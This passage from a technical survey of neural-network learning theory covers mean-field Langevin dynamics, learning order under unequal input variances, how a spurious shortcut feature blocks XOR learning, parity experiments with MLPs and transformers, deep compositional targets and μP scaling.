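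The excess over the minimum shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2λt/K), where K is the log-Sobolev constant, which measures how slowly noise moves neurons between separate low regions of ψ. Noise also helps a finite network stay close to the infinite one, because it makes old errors decay instead of grow. Chen, Ren and Wang, and separately Suzuki, Nitanda and Wu, proved in 2022 that the limit holds uniformly in time, so the error bound does not grow as training continues. However, the required width and training time both increase with K.

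K can be very large. Concentrating neurons around a few useful directions in d dimensions raises the entropy term by an amount of order d, so the temperature λ has to be about 1/d for the loss to outweigh it. The general bound on K grows exponentially in 1/λ, and therefore in d.

In 2023, Suzuki, Wu, Oko and Nitanda proved that mean-field Langevin dynamics can learn a product of k inputs from order d samples, whatever k is, with computation exponential in d. *Learning Multi-Index Models with Neural Networks via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and Erdogdu, 2024) summarises this result and extends it to nearly arbitrary targets that depend on a few directions. The number of samples is of order d_eff, up to logarithms, while the width and the number of steps are exponential in d_eff. The effective dimension d_eff is the total variance of the inputs divided by their average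 variance along the relevant directions.

If all directions have equal variance, d_eff = d, and at d = 100 the exponential factor is about e¹⁰⁰, or 3 × 10⁴³. If one relevant direction has √d times the variance of the others, d_eff falls to about √d, so for d = 10,000 it is about 100. The training time becomes close to polynomial in d only when nearly all the variance lies along relevant directions.

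Learning C from order d samples is consistent with its leap of 3, because the query bound constrains only the ratio q/τ² of queries to squared tolerance, which must be at least of order d³ for C. With order d samples, τ is about 1/√d, so 1/τ² is about d and the learner still needs order d² queries. A network of exponential width computes far more gradient entries than that. For sparse targets, the guarantee therefore shows that gradient training can succeed with few samples, but with much more computation than checking every possible support.

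When the inputs are Gaussian and the direction is unknown, the learner has no short list of candidate directions to check. If the generative exponent is above 2, the statistical query (SQ) bounds imply that any SQ learner needs exponential computation to learn from order d samples, so the large amount of computation is not just a weakness of the proof.

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues also found that training can reach a small loss in polynomial time if the weight vectors stay on the unit sphere. The sphere's positive curvature keeps K small as long as 1/λ is below a certain multiple of d. The result applies to the continuous-time, infinitely wide dynamics, and it requires that some network with widely spread neurons fit the target. Such targets generally depend on a number of directions that grows with d, so the result does not cover sparse targets.

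In practice, moderate noise can reduce the amount of data needed. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) reports the test error of noisy SGD on sparse products for different dataset sizes and noise levels. The error drops sharply once the dataset is large enough, and moderate noise lowers the size at which this happens. A plain mean-field theory predicts roughly where the drop occurs but makes it too gradual. With one more set of parameters, the theory reproduces both the position and the sharpness of the drop.

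*The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Shang, Wakayama and colleagues, 2026) describes what the noisy dynamics converge to when the weights lie on a sphere, the inputs are Gaussian and the target's form matches the network's activation. At low temperature, the final distribution of weights has a spike near each relevant direction, even though the entropy term penalises such concentration. The spikes appear in a sharp transition at a temperature of order 1. For some symmetric targets, w and −w are indistinguishable, so the weights concentrate around the pair.

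The spikes also explain why the network needs so few samples. Once the neurons have gathered around M relevant directions, the network only has to estimate those directions and their output weights. Shang and colleagues proved that the squared error is then of order Md/n, up to logarithmic factors, which is essentially the best possible rate. With M = 2, d = 1,000 and n = 200,000, Md/n is 0.01.

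## What does the analysis say about feature learning in other networks?

Three conclusions from the two-layer analysis might hold more widely: a network finds features in a certain order, finding the easier parts of a target can make it possible to find later parts, and the loss affects which parts the network finds. The proofs assume two layers of weights, and most also assume independent inputs. Experiments and newer theorems test the conclusions outside these conditions.

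### Order of learning when inputs have different variances

Networks that theorists can solve often learn in a particular order. Simon and colleagues describe deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation function. These networks first learn the directions in which inputs and outputs are most strongly correlated, whereas for sparse targets the order depends on which monomials share inputs.

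Turnbull and colleagues make numerical predictions for two-layer networks whose Gaussian inputs have unequal variances. Their simplified equation, the feature ODE, has one variable a_i for each relevant input and one output weight b for each term of the target. For z₁ + z₁z₂, with each z_i rescaled to variance 1, the loss is

½(1 − c₁a₁b₁)² + ½(1 − c₂a₁a₂b₂)²,

and all four variables follow its gradient downhill. Up to constants that depend on the activation, c₁ is √γ₁ and c₂ is √(γ₁γ₂), where γ_i is the variance of input i before rescaling. Terms with low-variance inputs therefore take longer to learn. Each a_i starts at a₀ = 1/√d and each b at zero, which gives these approximate learning times for targets with a single term:

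| Target | Predicted learning time |
|---|---|
| z_i | (1/c) × ln(2/(a₀√c)) |
| (z_i² − 1)/√2 | π/(2√2 c a₀) |
| z_i z_j | π/(2 c a₀) |

For equal c, the network should learn a square √2 times faster than a product of two different inputs.

Turnbull and colleagues checked the predicted times by training networks with 8,192 neurons and 100 inputs, using a fresh batch of 4,000 samples at each step. The predictions agreed closely with training for linear targets, and slightly less well for quadratic targets on high-variance inputs. The researchers did not test cubic targets because the predicted times were too long.

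On staircases of two and three steps, the loss fell in stages at roughly the predicted times. But these networks had only two or three inputs, whose variances differed by a factor of about 700 to 1,000, and the stages appeared only when that factor was large. The experiments support the idea that the steps are learned in order, though they cannot show how training time depends on d.

The equation also shows how an easy term helps the network learn a harder one. The weight b₂ grows at a rate proportional to a₁a₂, and with the variances of the two-step experiment, a₁ increases roughly fourfold while the network learns z₁. In the dimension-free dynamics, the network could not start learning z₁z₂ without z₁. Here a₁ and a₂ start above zero, so z₁ only speeds up the learning of z₁z₂.

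The feature ODE fails when neurons specialise, because it treats them as a uniform population. On a target made of the squares of two inputs, about 500 of roughly 8,000 neurons grew far more than the rest, and the loss fell earlier than the ODE predicted. The mean-field equation can describe this split because it follows the whole distribution of neurons, but it is much harder to solve.

### When an easy feature blocks a harder one

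With dependent inputs, an easy feature can also prevent the network from learning a harder one. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied the label y = −x₁x₂ with a third input x₃ that equals y with probability 1 − λ and −y otherwise. The input x₃ is a shortcut because it predicts most training labels but plays no part in the rule that generates them. The other inputs are random signs. Online SGD trains both layers of a two-layer ReLU network on the logistic loss, as in Glasgow's 2023 proof for XOR alone.

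The network provably learns the shortcut instead of XOR if λ is well below 1/log d. After about (log d)/η steps from a small enough initialization, accuracy tends to 1 on inputs where x₃ agrees with the label and to 0 where it disagrees. Without the shortcut, that many steps would be enough to learn XOR. This version of the theorem uses batches larger than Glasgow's by a power of d, so a shortage of data does not explain the failure to learn XOR.

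Training goes through three phases. In the first, very short phase, the weight on x₃ takes the same sign as the output weight in every neuron. In the second, the weight on x₃ grows exponentially. The weights on the XOR inputs, x₁ and x₂, grow too, but from a much smaller base, because neither input correlates with the label on its own. In the third phase, which takes up most of training, the network already classifies most samples correctly. These samples contribute little to the gradient of the logistic loss, so the XOR weights almost stop growing.

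In a staircase, multiplying the label by the first feature reveals the next one. The shortcut x₃ doesn't reveal x₁ or x₂ this way, because the product of y and x₃ is a sign independent of x₁ and x₂. Learning the shortcut only reduces the error from which the network could learn XOR. Once the network has fitted the best multiple of x₃, the average signal about x₁x₂ is 4λ(1 − λ) times its initial value, which is 36% for λ = 0.1 and 4% for λ = 0.01. This fraction is the same for the squared loss and the logistic loss.

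If λ stays constant as d grows, some signal remains, and the network may learn XOR later. LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed a simplified model of one neuron, in which the XOR weight eventually grows at the rate

2λ(1 − λ) × log((1 − λ)/λ).

If this weight starts at 0.001, it overtakes the shortcut after about 18 units of rescaled time for λ = 0.1, 84 for λ = 0.01 and 570 for λ = 0.001. In simulations with d = 100 and ten neurons, several neurons learned XOR around step 500 when λ was large enough. The shortcut weakened but did not disappear, and different neurons represented the two features. There is still no proof for the whole network, and LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest looking for one by taking the mean-field limit.

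The result is relevant to two methods for reducing a network's reliance on shortcuts. Just Train Twice assumes that networks learn shortcuts faster than the intended features, which is true here. Deep Feature Reweighting assumes that the network has learned both and that only the last layer weights them badly. The simulations with larger λ fit that assumption, but under the theorem's conditions the network has hardly learned the intended feature.

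### Parities in MLPs and transformers

In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared a three-layer fully connected network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) with a small transformer, the architecture behind large language models. The label was the parity of about half the input bits, which is equivalent to their product when the bits are written as ±1. In some experiments, Paren flipped a share of the labels at random. Both networks were trained on batches of 256 with versions of Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

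With 10,000 steps and no flipped labels, the MLP benefited from more data. It reliably learned parities on 16 bits from 8,000 samples and on 22 bits from 80,000. The transformer also managed 16 bits from 8,000 samples, but more data made it worse, and with fresh samples at every step it failed above 10 bits. Its results on 18 bits show why:

| Training samples | 10,000 steps: training / test accuracy | Steps proportional to samples: training / test accuracy |
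|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99% / 54% | 82% / 49% |
| 8,000 | 89% / 76% | 87% / 71% |
| 24,000 | 59% / 55% | 79% / 61% |
| 80,000 | 51% / 50% | 100% / 100% |

The transformer memorised the data when trained on 2,400 samples for 10,000 steps. When trained on 80,000 samples, it could not fit even the training labels in 10,000 steps, but it reached perfect accuracy in 100,000. More varied data therefore slowed training without lowering the accuracy the transformer could eventually reach.

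Reusing samples also helps two-layer networks under the squared loss, but it does so by transforming the label, which doesn't help when labels take only two values. The transformer's slowdown must therefore have another cause. Paren suggests that the signal in each gradient becomes weaker relative to the noise as the data become more varied, but does not measure this. Of the three schedules tried, training on a tenth of the data for the first 90% of the steps and on all of it afterwards worked best.

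Another experiment combined one strong feature, a parity that always matched the label, with five weak ones that matched it 60% of the time. Each feature used its own set of bits. With 8,000 samples and 100,000 steps, both networks mostly failed to use a strong feature of 10 or more bits. When the weak features had only two bits each, both networks failed only when the strong feature reached 14 bits. Fresh samples improved the MLP's results but often made the transformer's worse. As with the XOR shortcut, the easy features share no inputs with the hard one, so learning them does not bring a network closer to learning it.

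The transformer was more robust to flipped labels than the MLP, but the MLP performed better on long parities. The comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and used different regularisation and a different learning rate. The experiments also do not test linear scaling, because the number of relevant bits grew with the length of the input.

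Neither study compares losses, so neither tests whether the loss affects what a network learns. Both also use labels that take two values, and no choice of loss can reduce the leap for such labels. A useful test would train deeper networks with different losses on labels that take three or more values, such as those of the target B.

### What further layers add

Each neuron in a two-layer network responds to a single weighted sum of the raw inputs. Once training has found the relevant inputs, all neurons can use them, but no neuron can compute a product and pass it to another neuron. A second layer of features lets the network build new features from those already learned.

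*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* proves that this can matter a great deal when the number of relevant inputs grows with d. Its main examples are deep quadratic functions, which multiply features in pairs, level by level. For d = 8, one such function is

(1/√3) × [½(x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈) + (1/√2)(x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈) + x₁x₂⋯x₈].

The function depends on every input, so the difficulty is finding which products of inputs occur in it, rather than finding a small set of relevant inputs. For d = 1,024, the function has ten levels and contains 1,023 of the 2^1024 possible monomials.

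A network of constant depth and polynomial width cannot even represent such a function well if its activations are smooth and its weight matrices are not too large. A polynomial of degree well below √d closely approximates the output of such a network, but at d = 1,024, monomials of degree √d = 32 or more make up 60% of the target's mean square. For large d, any such network has a mean squared error of at least 1/16, while predicting zero gives an error of 1.

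A network whose depth grows like log d can learn these functions in stages. Each layer forms all products of at most two features from its input and keeps those that correlate with the label. At d = 1,024, each layer tests about 2.1 million candidates. The product x₁x₂x₃x₄ is easy to find once x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ are available, because it is then a product of two features.

The number of samples is polynomial in d, but the bound is about d^10 per layer, ignoring logarithms. The training procedure also differs greatly from ordinary SGD, because it fits one layer at a time and one weight at a time, and sets small weights to zero. The trained network can be converted into a more standard one, but the paper leaves open whether running SGD on all layers at once would produce it.

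Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues (2026) studied a similar advantage for Gaussian inputs in *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods*. In their simplest case, the target first computes d^ε random quadratic functions of all the inputs, then a quadratic function of the results. A kernel method fits this target as a general polynomial of degree 4, which takes on the order of d⁴ samples. Learning the quadratic functions first should take about d^(2+ε) samples, since there are d^ε functions with about d² coefficients each. For d = 100 and ε = ½, that is about 100,000 samples instead of 100 million.

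For each pair of degree-2 features, the method averages their product, weighted by the label, and enters the result in a matrix, which has 5,050 rows at d = 100. The matrix's leading eigenvectors should reveal the hidden quadratic functions, which then serve as inputs for fitting the outer function. In experiments with ε = ½ and d between 80 and 140, the error changed when the number of samples was near the predicted d^2.5. The prediction depends on an unproved conjecture that the eigenvectors recover the functions accurately. The method also does not train a network by gradient descent.

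The leap framework says little about either kind of target, because it assumes a fixed number of relevant inputs or directions.

### Mean-field scaling in deep networks

Deep networks are harder to describe by distributions because a neuron in a later layer has one incoming weight for every neuron in the layer before. Its number of weights grows with the width, so it no longer corresponds to a point in a space of fixed dimension. *Mean Field Limit of the Learning Dynamics of Multilayer Neural Networks* (Nguyen, 2019) describes each neuron by a random rule that assigns it a weight for each type of neuron in the previous layer. Only the averages of these weights matter in the limit, because a neuron adds up signals from a very large population.

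Nguyen derived the limiting equations without a rigorous proof and found that different layers need different scalings. As a test, Nguyen trained four-layer networks with 100 to 1,600 neurons per layer to classify handwritten digits. The training curves of the wider networks nearly coincided, as the limit predicts.

Engineers use a related scaling called the maximal-update parametrization, or μP. For two layers, μP is the same as mean-field training. We can write the output as f = Σ v_j σ(w_j·x), without the factor 1/N, and use step sizes η/N for v_j and ηN for w_j, as Turnbull and colleagues did. If we set a_j = Nv_j, one step of SGD then changes a_j and w_j exactly as in the mean-field updates.

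In networks with more than two layers, μP keeps the usual initial scale of 1/√N for the hidden weights and uses the smaller scale 1/N only for the output layer. Simon and colleagues report that any scaling under which training neither stalls nor blows up has one of two infinite-width limits. The features either stay fixed during training, as in a kernel method, or change, as under μP.

The practical benefit is that one can tune settings on a small network, which takes less compute, and reuse them on a larger one. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, the best learning rate for transformers decreased with width under the standard scaling but stayed nearly constant under μP. The theory concerns infinite width and does not fully explain why the settings transfer so well at the widths used in practice.

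μP ensures that features can change, but it does not determine which features a network learns. Simon and colleagues describe an empirical rule for this, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues published in 2024. After training, the matrix W₁ᵀW₁ of first-layer weights is roughly proportional to the average of ∇f ∇fᵀ, where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the inputs. For a network that has learned z₁z₂ on Gaussian inputs, this average is 1 on the diagonal for the two relevant inputs and zero everywhere else. The rule then predicts that the first-layer weights concentrate on the support, which is what feature learning means for sparse targets. It often predicts the main directions of the weights accurately, but theorists have explained it only in part.

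### Are solvable models a good guide?

Simon and colleagues argue that researchers can observe every weight, gradient and training sample of a network, so the obstacle to a theory is complexity, not missing information. Solvable models reduce that complexity and suggest mechanisms to look for in real networks. Simon and colleagues concede that each solvable nonlinear model captures only part of what networks do, and that no common framework yet connects these models.

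One objection is that real data are very different from independent signs. Neighbouring pixels in an image are strongly correlated, and no fixed handful of pixels determines what the image shows. Theorists have relaxed some of these assumptions, for instance by replacing the relevant inputs with unknown directions or giving the inputs unequal variances. The objection is still serious, because the XOR shortcut shows that a single dependent input can reverse a conclusion.

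Simon and colleagues agree that the field needs a theory of learning and a theory of data, and they list the latter as an open problem. They are hopeful because very different kinds of data share statistical regularities. For example, images and sounds have power-law spectra, and word frequencies follow a power law in many languages. Models also often seem to learn from a few summary statistics, which a theory could use in place of the full data distribution.

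Unlike online SGD, practical training usually reuses samples, so the leap for correlation queries can overstate how hard a target is to learn. Adam's separate step sizes for each parameter also break the rotational symmetry behind several lower bounds. One analysis of adaptive optimisers predicts that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size, rather than in proportion to it, as for SGD. Simon and colleagues still consider it an open question why Adam trains large language models better than SGD.

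Critics also object that such models are too primitive to explain a large language model. Simon and colleagues reply that a theory of one component can be useful long before anyone has a theory of the whole, and they give μP as one example. μP does show what infinite-width limits can do, but it came from working out how the size of each update depends on width. The theory of sparse targets played no part in it and has yet to produce a practical tool of comparable value.
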